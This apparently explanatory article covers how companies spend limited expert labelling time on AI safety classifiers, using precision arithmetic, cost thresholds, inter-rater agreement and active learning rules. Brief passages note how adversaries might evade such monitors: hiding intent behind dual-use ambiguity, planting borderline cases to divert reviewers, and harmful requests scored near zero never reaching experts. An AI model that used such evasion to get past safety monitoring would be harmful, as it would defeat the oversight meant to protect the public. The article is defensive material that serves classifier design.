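# Allocating scarce expert labels across AI safety classifiers

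## Safety classifiers, their decision boundaries and the shortage of expert labels

A safety classifier is a model that scores a message or conversation for one kind of harm. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their chatbots and coding agents so that they can block a message, reroute it or send it for review. Some classifiers detect requests that would help someone build a mass-casualty weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and others detect signs that a user may be thinking of suicide. A classifier learns from labelled examples, most of which an ordinary annotator or another model can label easily. Borderline examples need a specialist, such as a virologist, a psychiatrist or a penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems, with permission, to find their weak points). An expert label is a specialist's judgment of one case under a written rule. Specialists can spend only a small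 part of their working time on labelling, so someone has to choose which cases they see.

### From a message to an action

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers built at Meta to estimate the probability that a piece of content C violates a policy P. The model takes the policy and the content as input, generates written reasoning, and outputs a verdict with a probability. Other classifiers don't take the policy as input and learn only from labelled examples. Both kinds produce a score, and the system acts when that score is above the operating threshold.

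The action taken when a classifier flags a request differs from company to company. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, answers requests that trigger Claude Fable 5's biology classifier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, describes two tiers. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks high-risk responses. Passing a live case to a stronger model or a person is called escalation. In the last step of OpenAI's process, staff manually review some accounts that have crossed a risk threshold.

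Three numbers describe how well a classifier performs: recall, the share of harmful cases it flags; the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags; and precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, so, treated as a single classifier, it had a recall of 82.9% and a false positive rate of 4.7%. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had a recall of 66.2% and a false positive rate of 1%, so recall improved but the false positive rate rose nearly fivefold. Recall doesn't account for false positives, and a system that refused every request would score 100%. The test gives no usable figure for precision, which depends on how common harmful requests are in real traffic.

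### Rare harm and false alarms

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent, though it warns that the figure could change materially as the company's methods improve. At that rate, a million messages would include 500 with such signs. A classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would correctly flag 475 of them, but it would also flag about 10,000 messages without such signs.

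| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with signs of suicidal thinking or intent | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Other messages | 9,995 | 989,505 | 999,500 |
| Total | 10,470 | 989,530 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,470 flagged messages, 475 are real, so precision is about 4.5%. The cause is the sheer number of harmless messages: 1% of almost a million swamps 95% of 500. In general, if π is the share of harmful cases, r the recall and f the false positive rate,

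precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For even half the flags to be correct at the same recall, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.048%, or one false alarm in every 2,100 harmless messages. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Requests for serious help with a biological weapon are presumably rarer than messages about suicide, so precision for them would be even lower.

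A specialist who read everything the classifier flags would therefore waste most of their time, because more than nineteen in twenty cases would be false alarms. Reading messages drawn at random would be far worse, with only one relevant message in 2,000.

### Where to set the threshold

A precision of 4.5% can still be worth having, because a miss and a false block rarely cost the same. Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, F the cost of a false block and M the cost of a miss. Blocking does damage only if the case was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Allowing does damage only if the case was harmful, so its expected cost is p × M. Blocking is cheaper when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

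p > F / (F + M)

With equal costs the threshold is 50%, which is where intuition tends to put it. With a false block at 10 and a miss at 1,000, it is 10/1,010, or about 1%. A request with a 2% chance of being harmful then costs 9.8 to block and 20 to allow, so the system should block it, even though 49 such requests in 50 are innocent. At the same prices, acting on all 10,470 flags in the example costs 99,950 in false blocks and avoids 475,000 in misses. (For self-harm the action is usually milder than a block. OpenAI moves sensitive conversations to safer models and points people to crisis lines, so a false alarm costs less.)

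Nobody knows F and M with any accuracy, and for the worst harms M is so large that applying the formula would mean blocking nearly everything. Anthropic did roughly this when it launched Fable 5, blocking almost all biology queries and accepting the false positives because misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related reroutings by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests.

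The formula also assumes that the score is a real probability, which it often isn't. Liu and colleagues found that their reasoning models gave scores bunched near 0 and 1. Such a model has usually reached its conclusion in its written reasoning before it states a verdict, so it gives the verdict with near-certainty even when the case is close. A 1% threshold on these scores would therefore correspond poorly to a 1% chance of harm. Averaging over several separate runs of reasoning helped a little. On one task, they had the model give a first verdict, answer narrower questions about the evidence and then give a final verdict. With the threshold set so that 90% of flags were correct, recall rose from 5% to 59%.

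### The classifier boundary and the policy boundary

The company's choice of operating threshold sets the classifier boundary, which is the set of cases whose score equals that threshold. The policy boundary is where well-informed experts applying the written rule would change their verdict. (OpenAI uses "policy boundary" more loosely, for the level of risk above which its monitor blocks a response.) The classifier and policy boundaries would coincide only if the classifier made no mistakes and the company wanted no room for error.

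A safety margin is a band of probably harmless cases that a company deliberately sets its classifier to block in order to catch more of the harmful ones just beyond. In a July 2026 post on the cyber safeguards of Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it had made this margin larger than for earlier models. When it returned the model to service that summer with a stricter classifier, Anthropic said that the classifier would mistakenly flag more routine coding and debugging.

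Some classifier errors come from a lack of subject knowledge. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of classifiers built to withstand attempts to bypass them, reports a false positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. The policy boundary is likely to run through expert material like the GPQA questions. Larger classifiers generally did better on these questions at the same level of robustness, so part of the gap may close as models improve, without extra labels.

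A third part comes from facts that the text doesn't contain. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, where dual use means serving both legitimate and harmful ends. Developing an exploit for a security flaw counts as high-risk dual use. Penetration testers do this work daily, but attackers do it too. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorization. A specialist who sees only the request may be no better able than the classifier to tell whether it is legitimate. Biology has the same difficulty, since making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against.

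Some people want the two lines to differ. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to use the ambiguity of dual-use work to hide their intent, so that a dangerous task passes for ordinary research. An adversary may also want to fill the borderline region, because a company is likely to send its reviewers there. A planted case is one that an adversary has made to look borderline.

A method that works only from scores can find only the classifier boundary. If two requests both score exactly at the threshold, it can't distinguish a student's homework question with some alarming vocabulary, which any toxicologist would clear in seconds, from a request that toxicologists would disagree about. Harmful requests that the classifier scores near zero are a worse problem, because ranking by closeness to the threshold would never send them to a specialist. Many of the formulas for choosing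 cases start from the score and have this weakness.

### Two uses of an expert's time

A company can ask a specialist to label a case either to improve the classifier or to decide a live case. The reading may feel the same to the specialist, but the value of the verdict depends on how much it improves the classifier in the first use, and on whether it leads to the right decision about that case in the second.

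A training label is useful because it improves the classifier's decisions on later cases. It isn't urgent, since the conversation it came from may have ended months ago. The best case to label is one whose verdict would correct the classifier on many others, so labeling the hundredth near-copy of a familiar borderline request adds almost nothing. In a live decision, that hundredth copy matters as much as the first, because a user is waiting and a wrong answer does its damage immediately. The best live case to send to a specialist is one where the specialist is likely to overturn the system's decision and where the mistake would have serious consequences. Review speed and queue length also matter for live decisions.

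Verdicts on live cases are worth reusing as training data, but they are a biased sample. They come only from cases the system had already selected, so they provide little information about the harm it missed.

For both uses, the central question is whether the selection method gives specialists cases that are really near the policy boundary or cases that an adversary has made to look borderline. If specialists review the planted cases, they have less time for the real borderline cases, which go unread.

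### How scarce expert labels are

The number of qualified people is hard to estimate because the evidence is indirect. OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, of whom more than 170 helped with its mental health work over a few months in 2025. Psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed more than 1,800 model responses. The biology panels are much smaller. In the July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI compares its models with 19 PhD scientists on one laboratory test, 12 on another, and 36 virologists recruited by SecureBio on a third. These figures count only the people recruited, and a bigger effort might well have found more.

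Results on the third test also suggest how narrow expertise is. Its questions are about virology experiments that have gone wrong, and an answer gets credit only if it identifies every true statement and no false one. The 36 virologists averaged 22.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5%, so a model might be able to take over some of the specialists' work. However, troubleshooting an experiment is a different skill from judging a request under a written rule, so the score doesn't establish that it could.

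Secrecy further limits the supply of expert labels. OpenAI bases its biological safeguards partly on detailed scenarios, each specifying a pathogen and a type of attacker. It has shown these only to selected outside parties, because the details could help an attacker. Labelling that relies on such material shouldn't be given to a large contract workforce, however well trained.

The clearest account of labeling speed comes from Meta and covers social media content rather than weapons. According to Liu and colleagues, policy staff first label a few hundred examples to set the standard, and training expert reviewers then takes a couple of months. The trained reviewers produce roughly a few hundred labels a week, but many labels need several rounds of feedback and correction, each adding several weeks. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at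 least ten times as much. At 300 labels a week, such reviewers would need about 35 weeks to label the 10,470 flags from the earlier example, and the million messages in that example are a small fraction of one day's traffic on a large chatbot. Training a virologist takes years rather than months. Specialists also disagree, which researchers measure with statistics such as Cohen's kappa, so a hard case may need two or three of them.

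Companies have tried to use fewer labels, for example by giving a model the written policy to reason from. OpenAI tested two open models of this type in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). It gave them several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy. The larger model scored 46.3%. OpenAI added that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. Models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the gap may be smaller now.

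Another way is to add unlabelled data. Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, trained a small classifier on 2,000 labelled prompts plus a large unlabelled set. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 85.6%, compared with 82.8% for training on the 2,000 labels alone and 87.0% for training on all 77,000. On a test set from a different source, adding the unlabelled data lowered F1 from 65.9% to 58.5%. The prompts also covered general harms, many of which non-specialists can recognise.

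The largest reported saving in labels comes from Meta. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and gets a reward for good ones, often did as well with a few hundred examples as conventional training did with tens of thousands. A small panel of specialists could produce that many labels, but each label then matters more. One of the three tasks had only 200 training examples, so a single wrong label made up half a percent of the training data.

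## Writing the rule and measuring expert agreement before buying labels

If a policy rule leaves a question open, two well-informed experts can apply it faithfully and reach opposite verdicts, so the label depends on which expert got the case. The first hours of expert time are therefore often better spent clarifying the rule's wording than labeling individual cases.

Suppose a company has 5,000 borderline biology requests waiting, and 600 of them depend on whether helping a patient read a toxicology report counts as help with toxicology. At 300 expert labels a week, those 600 would take two weeks. One sentence in the rule settles all of them, and an ordinary annotator or a model can apply it. Writing the rule before buying labels also matters because a later change to the rule can invalidate labels the company has already paid for.

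### Anthropic's rewritten biology rules

The August 2026 revision of Claude Fable 5's biology classifier is a good public example. The classifier's "constitution" is a set of written rules for which requests to catch and which to let through. Over several weeks, Anthropic staff rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail and sought feedback from experts inside and outside the company. They made training data from the new rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful requests and dual-use research. This produced the 85% drop in biology reroutings (Anthropic calls them fallbacks) in the company's own tests. Anthropic expects the improvement mainly in everyday health questions, education and clinical work.

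Anthropic gives no figure for harmful requests missed before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether recall suffered. The drop in fallbacks doesn't settle this, because a classifier that never fired would eliminate them entirely. The update also let through many requests that the old safety margin had blocked, and Anthropic doesn't separate that effect from the effect of clearer rules. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so the new rule mostly separates everyday or clinical questions from professional research. Experts can probably agree on that distinction more easily than on the hardest one, between honest and malicious research, which they didn't have to make.

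*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that clearer wording produces more consistent verdicts. In the study, a panel of language models judged compliance with written rules in 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. Revising the ambiguous rules made the panel significantly more consistent, and so did instructions on how to interpret them. Consistent verdicts aren't necessarily correct, though. Labelers would agree almost perfectly when applying a rule against every message that names a pathogen, but the resulting classifier would be useless.

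OpenAI's moderation team had learned the same lesson with human annotators. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that imprecise instructions made annotators rely on their own judgment, and that the resulting inconsistent labels gave the model conflicting examples to learn from. The team held regular sessions on edge cases and on disagreements between annotators and auditors, then added definitions and examples to the instructions. Some of this work doesn't need a specialist. *Thomson* (2026), which includes a workflow for expert labelling, recommends first checking a draft guideline against a checklist, so that experts don't spend their time finding obvious gaps.

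### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two experts give the same verdict. It flatters them, because two people handing out verdicts at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance is negative. Take two experts, A and B, who each judge the same 100 cases:

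| | B: harmful | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| A: harmless | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Experts A and B agree on 75 of 100 cases. A calls 45% of the cases harmful and B calls 40% harmful. If they kept those rates but chose at random, both would say "harmful" on 0.45 × 0.40 = 18% of cases and "harmless" on 0.55 × 0.60 = 33%, so chance agreement is 51%. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.49, which means the experts are about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

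The gap between raw agreement and kappa widens when one verdict dominates. Suppose each expert flags 2 cases in 100 and they never flag the same one. They agree on 96% of cases, yet kappa is about −0.02. *MHSafeEval* (2026) reports a milder version of this effect. A model and two experts judged whether counselling dialogues were harmful. The model agreed with the experts 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

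Kappa can also mislead in the opposite direction, because a lopsided sample can lower it even when experts rarely differ. For this reason, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports a prevalence-adjusted kappa beside the ordinary one. With two possible verdicts, the adjusted figure is twice the raw agreement minus one, which gives 0.92 for the example that scored −0.02. When the two statistics differ that much, the company should keep the four counts in the table. For rare harms, a simpler figure may be more useful: the share of cases called harmful by at least one expert that both experts called harmful. That share is 30 of 55 in the first example and 0 of 4 in the second.

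### How far clinicians agree

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time when scoring model responses about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide. The clinicians judged whether the response was desirable, but a self-harm classifier needs labels for whether the user is at risk. OpenAI didn't report kappa, which would have been between 0.42 and 0.54 if the clinicians had called half of the responses undesirable.

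Two studies from 2026 found different levels of agreement among clinicians. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses on eight five-point scales after a 90-minute calibration session. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a statistic for numerical ratings, and the study counts anything below 0.40 as poor. Responses on suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that allows for more than two raters.

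The wording of the rubrics may explain part of the difference. Jafari and colleagues found the lowest reliability on whether a response set proper boundaries and disclaimers. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 because almost none reminded the user that they were talking to an AI. Another thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Bentley and colleagues wrote a rule for this case. A chatbot that doesn't explicitly disclose its AI status or remind the user of it gets the middle rating, "suboptimal but low potential for harm". Their clinicians worked through 30 such items, each with a definition.

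Jafari and colleagues interpret the split over boundaries as a conflict between clinical philosophies that no rubric could remove. That seems too strong for a safety classifier. A company can decide whether its rule requires a reminder, and a psychiatrist can apply the rule even if they disagree with it. But the two studies also differ in many other ways. All six clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study worked for Spring Health, which also employed the researchers, and they received feedback between rounds. Serious disagreement also remained despite the concrete items. A quarter of the ratings split two to one, and the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

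Bentley and colleagues also had their clinicians rate how suicidal each simulated user seemed, and 72% of those ratings matched the level the simulation was meant to portray. Most of the ratings that didn't match were one level too low. Some simulations may have portrayed the intended level poorly, so the match rate doesn't measure the clinicians' accuracy alone.

### What disagreement does to a classifier

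Expert disagreement limits measured accuracy. In the worked example, any verdict on one of the 25 split cases matches exactly one of the two experts, so a classifier that gets all 75 agreed cases right averages 87.5% against the pair, whatever it does with the rest. A classifier can therefore score higher than the experts' 75% agreement with each other, which people sometimes treat as the ceiling. Bentley and colleagues' model judge scored 0.81 against the clinicians' consensus, slightly above the 0.77 the clinicians reached among themselves, presumably because a consensus cancels some individual quirks.

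If only one expert labels the test set, a company may also choose a classifier just because it shares that expert's habits. If A labelled the test set, a classifier that copied A perfectly would score 100% and one that copied B perfectly would score 75%, even though nobody has shown that A is the better judge.

Training suffers similarly, because when near-identical cases carry opposite labels, the classifier either gives them middling scores or learns some accidental feature that separates them. If a quarter of the cases are contested, a training set of 200 examples, like Meta's smallest, contains about 50 labels that depend on who assigned them. If the rule is at fault, collecting more labels under it doesn't help much. *Why2Speak* (2026) gives an example from outside safety. Two people sorted 120 items into types, and one used a particular category 36 times while the other used it 16 times.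 The study attributes the low agreement to the scheme of categories and notes that an automatic labeller can't be more reliable than the scheme it applies.

### One expert on many cases, or several on few

A specialist panel that can produce 300 labels could judge 300 cases once or 100 cases three times. Judging 300 cases covers a wider range, while repeating judgments shows where the experts disagree and makes each case's final label more reliable.

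Later labels on the same case are usually worth less than earlier ones. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) measured how much other annotators' labels helped to predict a withheld one, using three sets of conversations labelled for emotion. The second label improved the prediction only 32–38% as much as the first. If safety labels follow the same pattern, this favours labelling more cases for training data over adding labels to the same cases.

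Test data is different because the verdict itself has to be right. In simulations from *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), allow-or-suppress decisions based on a single rating differed from those of the whole population of raters on 30% of items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another once the analysis took account of each rater's habits across items. No company will have 100 virologists rate one request, so small differences between classifiers on expert-labelled tests deserve some suspicion.

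A reasonable compromise is to collect one label for most training cases and two or three for each case in the pilot and test set. When a majority vote decides between two verdicts, the third expert only needs to label cases on which the first two disagree. At 75% agreement, this takes an average of 2.25 labels per case instead of 3 and never changes the result. It can't catch an error that both experts make. To help catch such errors, *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) uses a model as an extra check. Its two annotators disagreed on 4,032 of 27,819 labels. Adjudicators reviewed those and another 932 on which the annotators agreed but the model's label differed.

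### Settling a split, or keeping it

Majority vote is quick, but it quietly assumes that a miss and a false block cost the same. Suppose one of three toxicologists calls a request harmful. A majority vote records it as harmless and the dissent disappears. Yet at the costs used earlier, the company should block at a 1% chance of harm, and one dissenter in three could easily justify more than that. (One vote in three isn't a one-in-three probability of harm. The dissenter may have slipped, or may be the only one who knows the subfield.)

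Discussion can quickly resolve a disagreement when one expert has noticed a detail the others missed. It works less well when the experts have all seen the same facts but weigh them differently. The most senior or persistent expert may then prevail, and Jafari and colleagues warn that discussion in such cases can produce a false consensus.

The company can also keep the split by storing a two-to-one verdict as 0.67 and training the classifier to predict that share. It can then weigh false positives against false negatives when it sets the operating threshold. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) compares ways of modelling groups of like-minded annotators separately, which could show whether a dissent reflects a view shared by one group, but a panel of three is too small for that. Keeping the split is a poor way to handle disagreement caused by a badly written rule, because the classifier learns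 to reproduce the confusion.

### The "cannot tell" verdict

If the form accepts only "harmful" or "harmless", an expert must guess when the text doesn't contain enough information to decide. For example, the text may be a request to develop an exploit, with no other context. The form records that guess the same way as a considered judgment.

Letting raters answer "maybe" when both yes and no are reasonable fixes this cheaply. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item with that option worked as well as three without it for choosing the best automatic judge. The simulated raters used "maybe" exactly as instructed, but tired specialists might use it to avoid hard calls, so a company should watch how often each expert chooses it.

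Experts who answer "cannot tell" should say whether the case lacks a fact or the rule lacks an answer, and the company should store these answers separately from the others. According to Guerdan and colleagues, the available ratings in Civil Comments, a large dataset of online comments rated for toxicity, combine "not toxic" with "hard to say", so nobody can now recover which comments the raters found difficult. Doing the same with a safety classifier's labels would train it to treat unclear requests as harmless.

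### A pilot before the main purchase

A company can find most of these problems with a pilot of perhaps 200 cases, some drawn at random and some from near the operating threshold. Two experts label every case under the draft rule without seeing the classifier's score or each other's labels. It helps if one of them had no part in writing the rule, because the pilot then also tests whether a newcomer can understand it.

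Much smaller pilots give imprecise estimates of agreement. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, two experts labelled 198 outputs. The 95% interval for kappa ran from 0.69 to 0.85 on the whole sample, but from 0.57 to 0.91 on the 40 borderline cases. The study computed agreement before a third expert resolved the unclear cases. A company should also compute agreement before any discussion, because agreement computed afterwards mostly reflects the discussion rather than how consistently the experts label on their own.

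The next step is to sort the disagreements by cause. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes mistakes in carrying out the task, ambiguous policy and differences in values. When specialists judge short pieces of text, missing context should be a fourth category.

| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip or misread task | The expert reverses the verdict on a second reading | Clearer instructions, more practice |
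| Unclear rule | The experts read the same clause differently | Rewrite the clause and add an example |
| Missing context | The experts assume different facts about the user | Supply more of the conversation, or write a default into the rule |
| Real difference of judgment | The experts accept the same reading and the same facts | The policy's owner decides, or the company keeps the split |

Telling the causes apart takes some care. Oesterling and colleagues examined 350 conversations, each rated by 123 people who were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response. They fitted a simple, readable model to each person's labels, because asking people for their reasons takes time and may not reveal how they really decided. They found that some people had misread the task and marked safe responses as unsafe because the user's message was harmful. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject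 without refusing, and the policy was unclear about whether that was good enough.

With two specialists and 200 cases, asking the experts why they disagreed is probably still the practical choice, and a company can test their answers. If they seem to have assumed different facts, it can add the missing fact and ask for labels again. If both now label the request "harmless" when it comes with proof of authorisation and "harmful" when it comes from an intruder, they disagreed because the original case lacked context.

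Suppose that 12 of the 25 splits in the worked example come from one unclear clause, 6 from missing context, 3 from slips and 4 from real differences of judgment. Rewriting the clause is then the most worthwhile fix, because it could raise agreement from 75% to 87% before the company buys another label. The experts should test the new wording on fresh cases, since they will remember the old ones. If most of the remaining splits are real differences of judgment, further rewriting won't help much and the company can start the main purchase.

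The pilot also affects how an algorithm should choose the later cases. In active learning, an algorithm picks the cases that experts label. The most common form, uncertainty sampling, picks the cases the current classifier is least sure about. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that such methods usually assume each case has one true label and that the expert always supplies it. If experts are evenly split on a case, 50% is the correct score for the classifier to give. Uncertainty sampling will then keep sending experts similar cases, even though more labels can't remove the uncertainty.

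One remedy they describe is to train a second model to predict how much experts will disagree, and then to choose the cases where that prediction differs most from the classifier's own uncertainty. A request is worth labelling if the classifier is uncertain about it but experts would probably all agree. They also suggest choosing the expert along with the case. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test a complete system. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) tests existing algorithms on labels from real people who could make mistakes or decline to answer, where earlier studies had mostly simulated them. However, its annotators were crowd workers rather than experts. Two hundred doubly labelled cases are probably too few to train a good predictor of disagreement, but they are enough to show which kinds of request experts disagree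 about, and the company can cap how many of those requests the algorithm sends to experts.

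## Scoring cases to choose which ones experts label

Once experts can apply the rule consistently, the company can buy labels in quantity, but it has to choose a few hundred cases from a pool that may hold millions. Active learning scores each unlabelled case by how useful its label is likely to be. The scoring formulas measure different things, so on a safety classifier with a low operating threshold, they can select entirely different cases for experts to label.

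### The active learning loop

MIT's *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, a set of course notes, describes the standard procedure. With a budget of 300 expert labels, it might go like this:

1. Experts label a seed set of 100 cases drawn at random, and the company trains a first classifier on them.
2. The classifier scores every case left in the pool.
3. A selection rule ranks the cases, and the company takes a batch of 50.
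4. Experts label the batch.
5. The company retrains the classifier on all the labels so far and returns to step 2.
6. It stops when the budget runs out or when the classifier is accurate enough on a separate validation set.

The validation set should be a random sample, because selection rules pick unusual cases by design. If one message in 2,000 is harmful, a seed set of 100 random messages will probably include no harmful ones, so the company has to add some known harmful examples.

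Smaller batches keep the ranking current but require more rounds of retraining. *Multilingual Hope Speech Detection* (2025), which trains text classifiers, adds 20 labels a round. *Balancing Uncertainty and Diversity of Samples* (Arya, Basha and colleagues, 2026) adds about 2,500 images a round. The number of cases a panel of specialists can label per round will be much closer to 20.

### Rules that use one classifier's score

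Uncertainty sampling has three common versions. Let p₁ be the classifier's probability for its most likely verdict and p₂ its probability for the second most likely.

| Rule | Formula | Case to label first |
|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 1 − p₁ | Highest value |
| Margin | p₁ − p₂ | Lowest value |
| Entropy | −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all verdicts | Highest value |

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0.

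With only two verdicts, the three rules rank cases identically, starting with those scored at 50%, so it doesn't matter which one a company uses. With more categories, the rankings can differ. Suppose a classifier that sorts cyber requests into Anthropic's four categories gives request X probabilities of 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 and 0, and request Y probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Margin ranks X first because its top two categories are nearly tied. Least confidence and entropy rank Y first because its probability is spread across all four categories. X is probably the better use of an expert if its top two categories lead to different actions, but the near-tie hardly matters if they lead to the same one.

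A fourth rule picks the cases closest to the operating threshold t. It's best to measure the distance in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because differences in probability are misleading near zero. Scores of 0.1% and 1.9% are both 0.9 percentage points from a 1% threshold, but the first is a tenth of the threshold and the second is less than double it.

### Uncertain cases and boundary cases

If a company blocks every case that scores 1% or higher, the system already blocks a case that scores 50%. A label would change that decision only if it brought the score below 1%. Uncertainty sampling would still rank this case first for labeling.

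Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that a measure of uncertainty should start from the decision and its costs. They define uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects after taking the best available action. For a classifier that either blocks or allows, with F the cost of a false block and M the cost of a miss, this becomes

uncertainty = min(p × M, (1 − p) × F)

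The table uses the earlier costs of 10 for a false block and 1,000 for a miss, which put the threshold at about 1%.

| Score | Entropy (bits) | Cheaper action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | Allow | 1.0 |
| 0.5% | 0.05 | Allow | 5.0 |
| 1% | 0.08 | Block | 9.9 |
| 2% | 0.14 | Block | 9.8 |
| 50% | 1.00 | Block | 5.0 |
| 95% | 0.29 | Block | 0.5 |

Expected cost peaks at the operating threshold. A case with a 50% probability of being harmful has the same expected cost as one with a 0.5% probability, although its entropy is about 20 times higher. Entropy and expected cost would peak at the same probability only if misses and false blocks had equal costs.

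Labels for cases scored at 50% can still be useful. If the classifier gives 50% to a whole family of harmless clinical questions, a few "harmless" labels from experts could unblock all of them, which would help a company trying to reduce false positives. The threshold rule also requires the classifier to distinguish a 0.5% case from a 2% case, which is difficult when scores bunch near 0 and 1, as they did in Meta's reasoning models. It may be safer to rank the pool by score and label the cases just above and below the cutoff, without relying on the probabilities themselves, though this still finds only the classifier's boundary.

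### Disagreement among several models

A single score of 50% doesn't show why the classifier is uncertain. The uncertainty may be reducible, meaning that more labels would remove it, or irreducible, meaning that it would remain however many labels the company bought, for example because experts would always split on the case. Researchers often call these epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

One way to separate them is to train a committee of classifiers on the same labels, with random differences such as their starting weights. A version that takes less compute runs one neural network several times with different parts switched off at random. Query by committee picks the cases the members disagree on most. If a share v of the members would block a case, their disagreement is the entropy of v, which is highest when they split evenly.

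Counting votes ignores how confident each member is. Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) takes this into account by using mutual information, which measures how much a label is expected to reveal about which member is right:

mutual information = entropy of the mean score − mean of the members' entropies

The entropy of the mean score is the committee's total uncertainty. The mean of the members' entropies is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which member to trust. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026), which applies the formula to questions for an expert, explains that the difference between the two is large when candidate models make confident, conflicting predictions and the expert's answers aren't inherently noisy.

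Take four cases and three models:

| Case | Scores | Mean score | Entropy of the mean | Mean of the entropies | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.05, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| D | 0.02, 0.02, 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.78 |

For case B, the three entropies are 0.29, 1 and 0.29 bits, which average 0.52. Subtracting that from 1 leaves 0.48.

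Ranking by entropy puts A and B first. Ranking by mutual information puts D first and B second, and A scores zero. In case D, two models assign a very low probability that the request is harmful and the third assigns a very high one, so either expert verdict will be strong evidence against at least one model. In case A, all three models assign a probability of 50%, so neither verdict favours one model over another. A request to develop an exploit, with no sign of who is asking, could look like case A.

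### When agreement and disagreement mislead

Mutual information suits a limited expert budget better than entropy, but it can miss cases worth labelling. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that the mean of the entropies is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and it can be very inaccurate. Three classifiers with almost no toxicology in their training data might all give 0.5 to a question that any toxicologist would clear immediately. The formula would treat this uncertainty as irreducible, even though a few labels could remove it. A company can check for this by sending ten cases like A to two experts. If the experts agree on nearly all of them, the uncertainty came from the classifiers' lack of knowledge, and the cases were worth labelling.

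Committee members can also all miss the same harmful request. If all three give it a score of 0.001, mutual information is zero and entropy is about 0.01 bits, so it will never be selected for expert labeling under either rule. Training more members on the same labels may not help, because a gap in those labels can affect every member.

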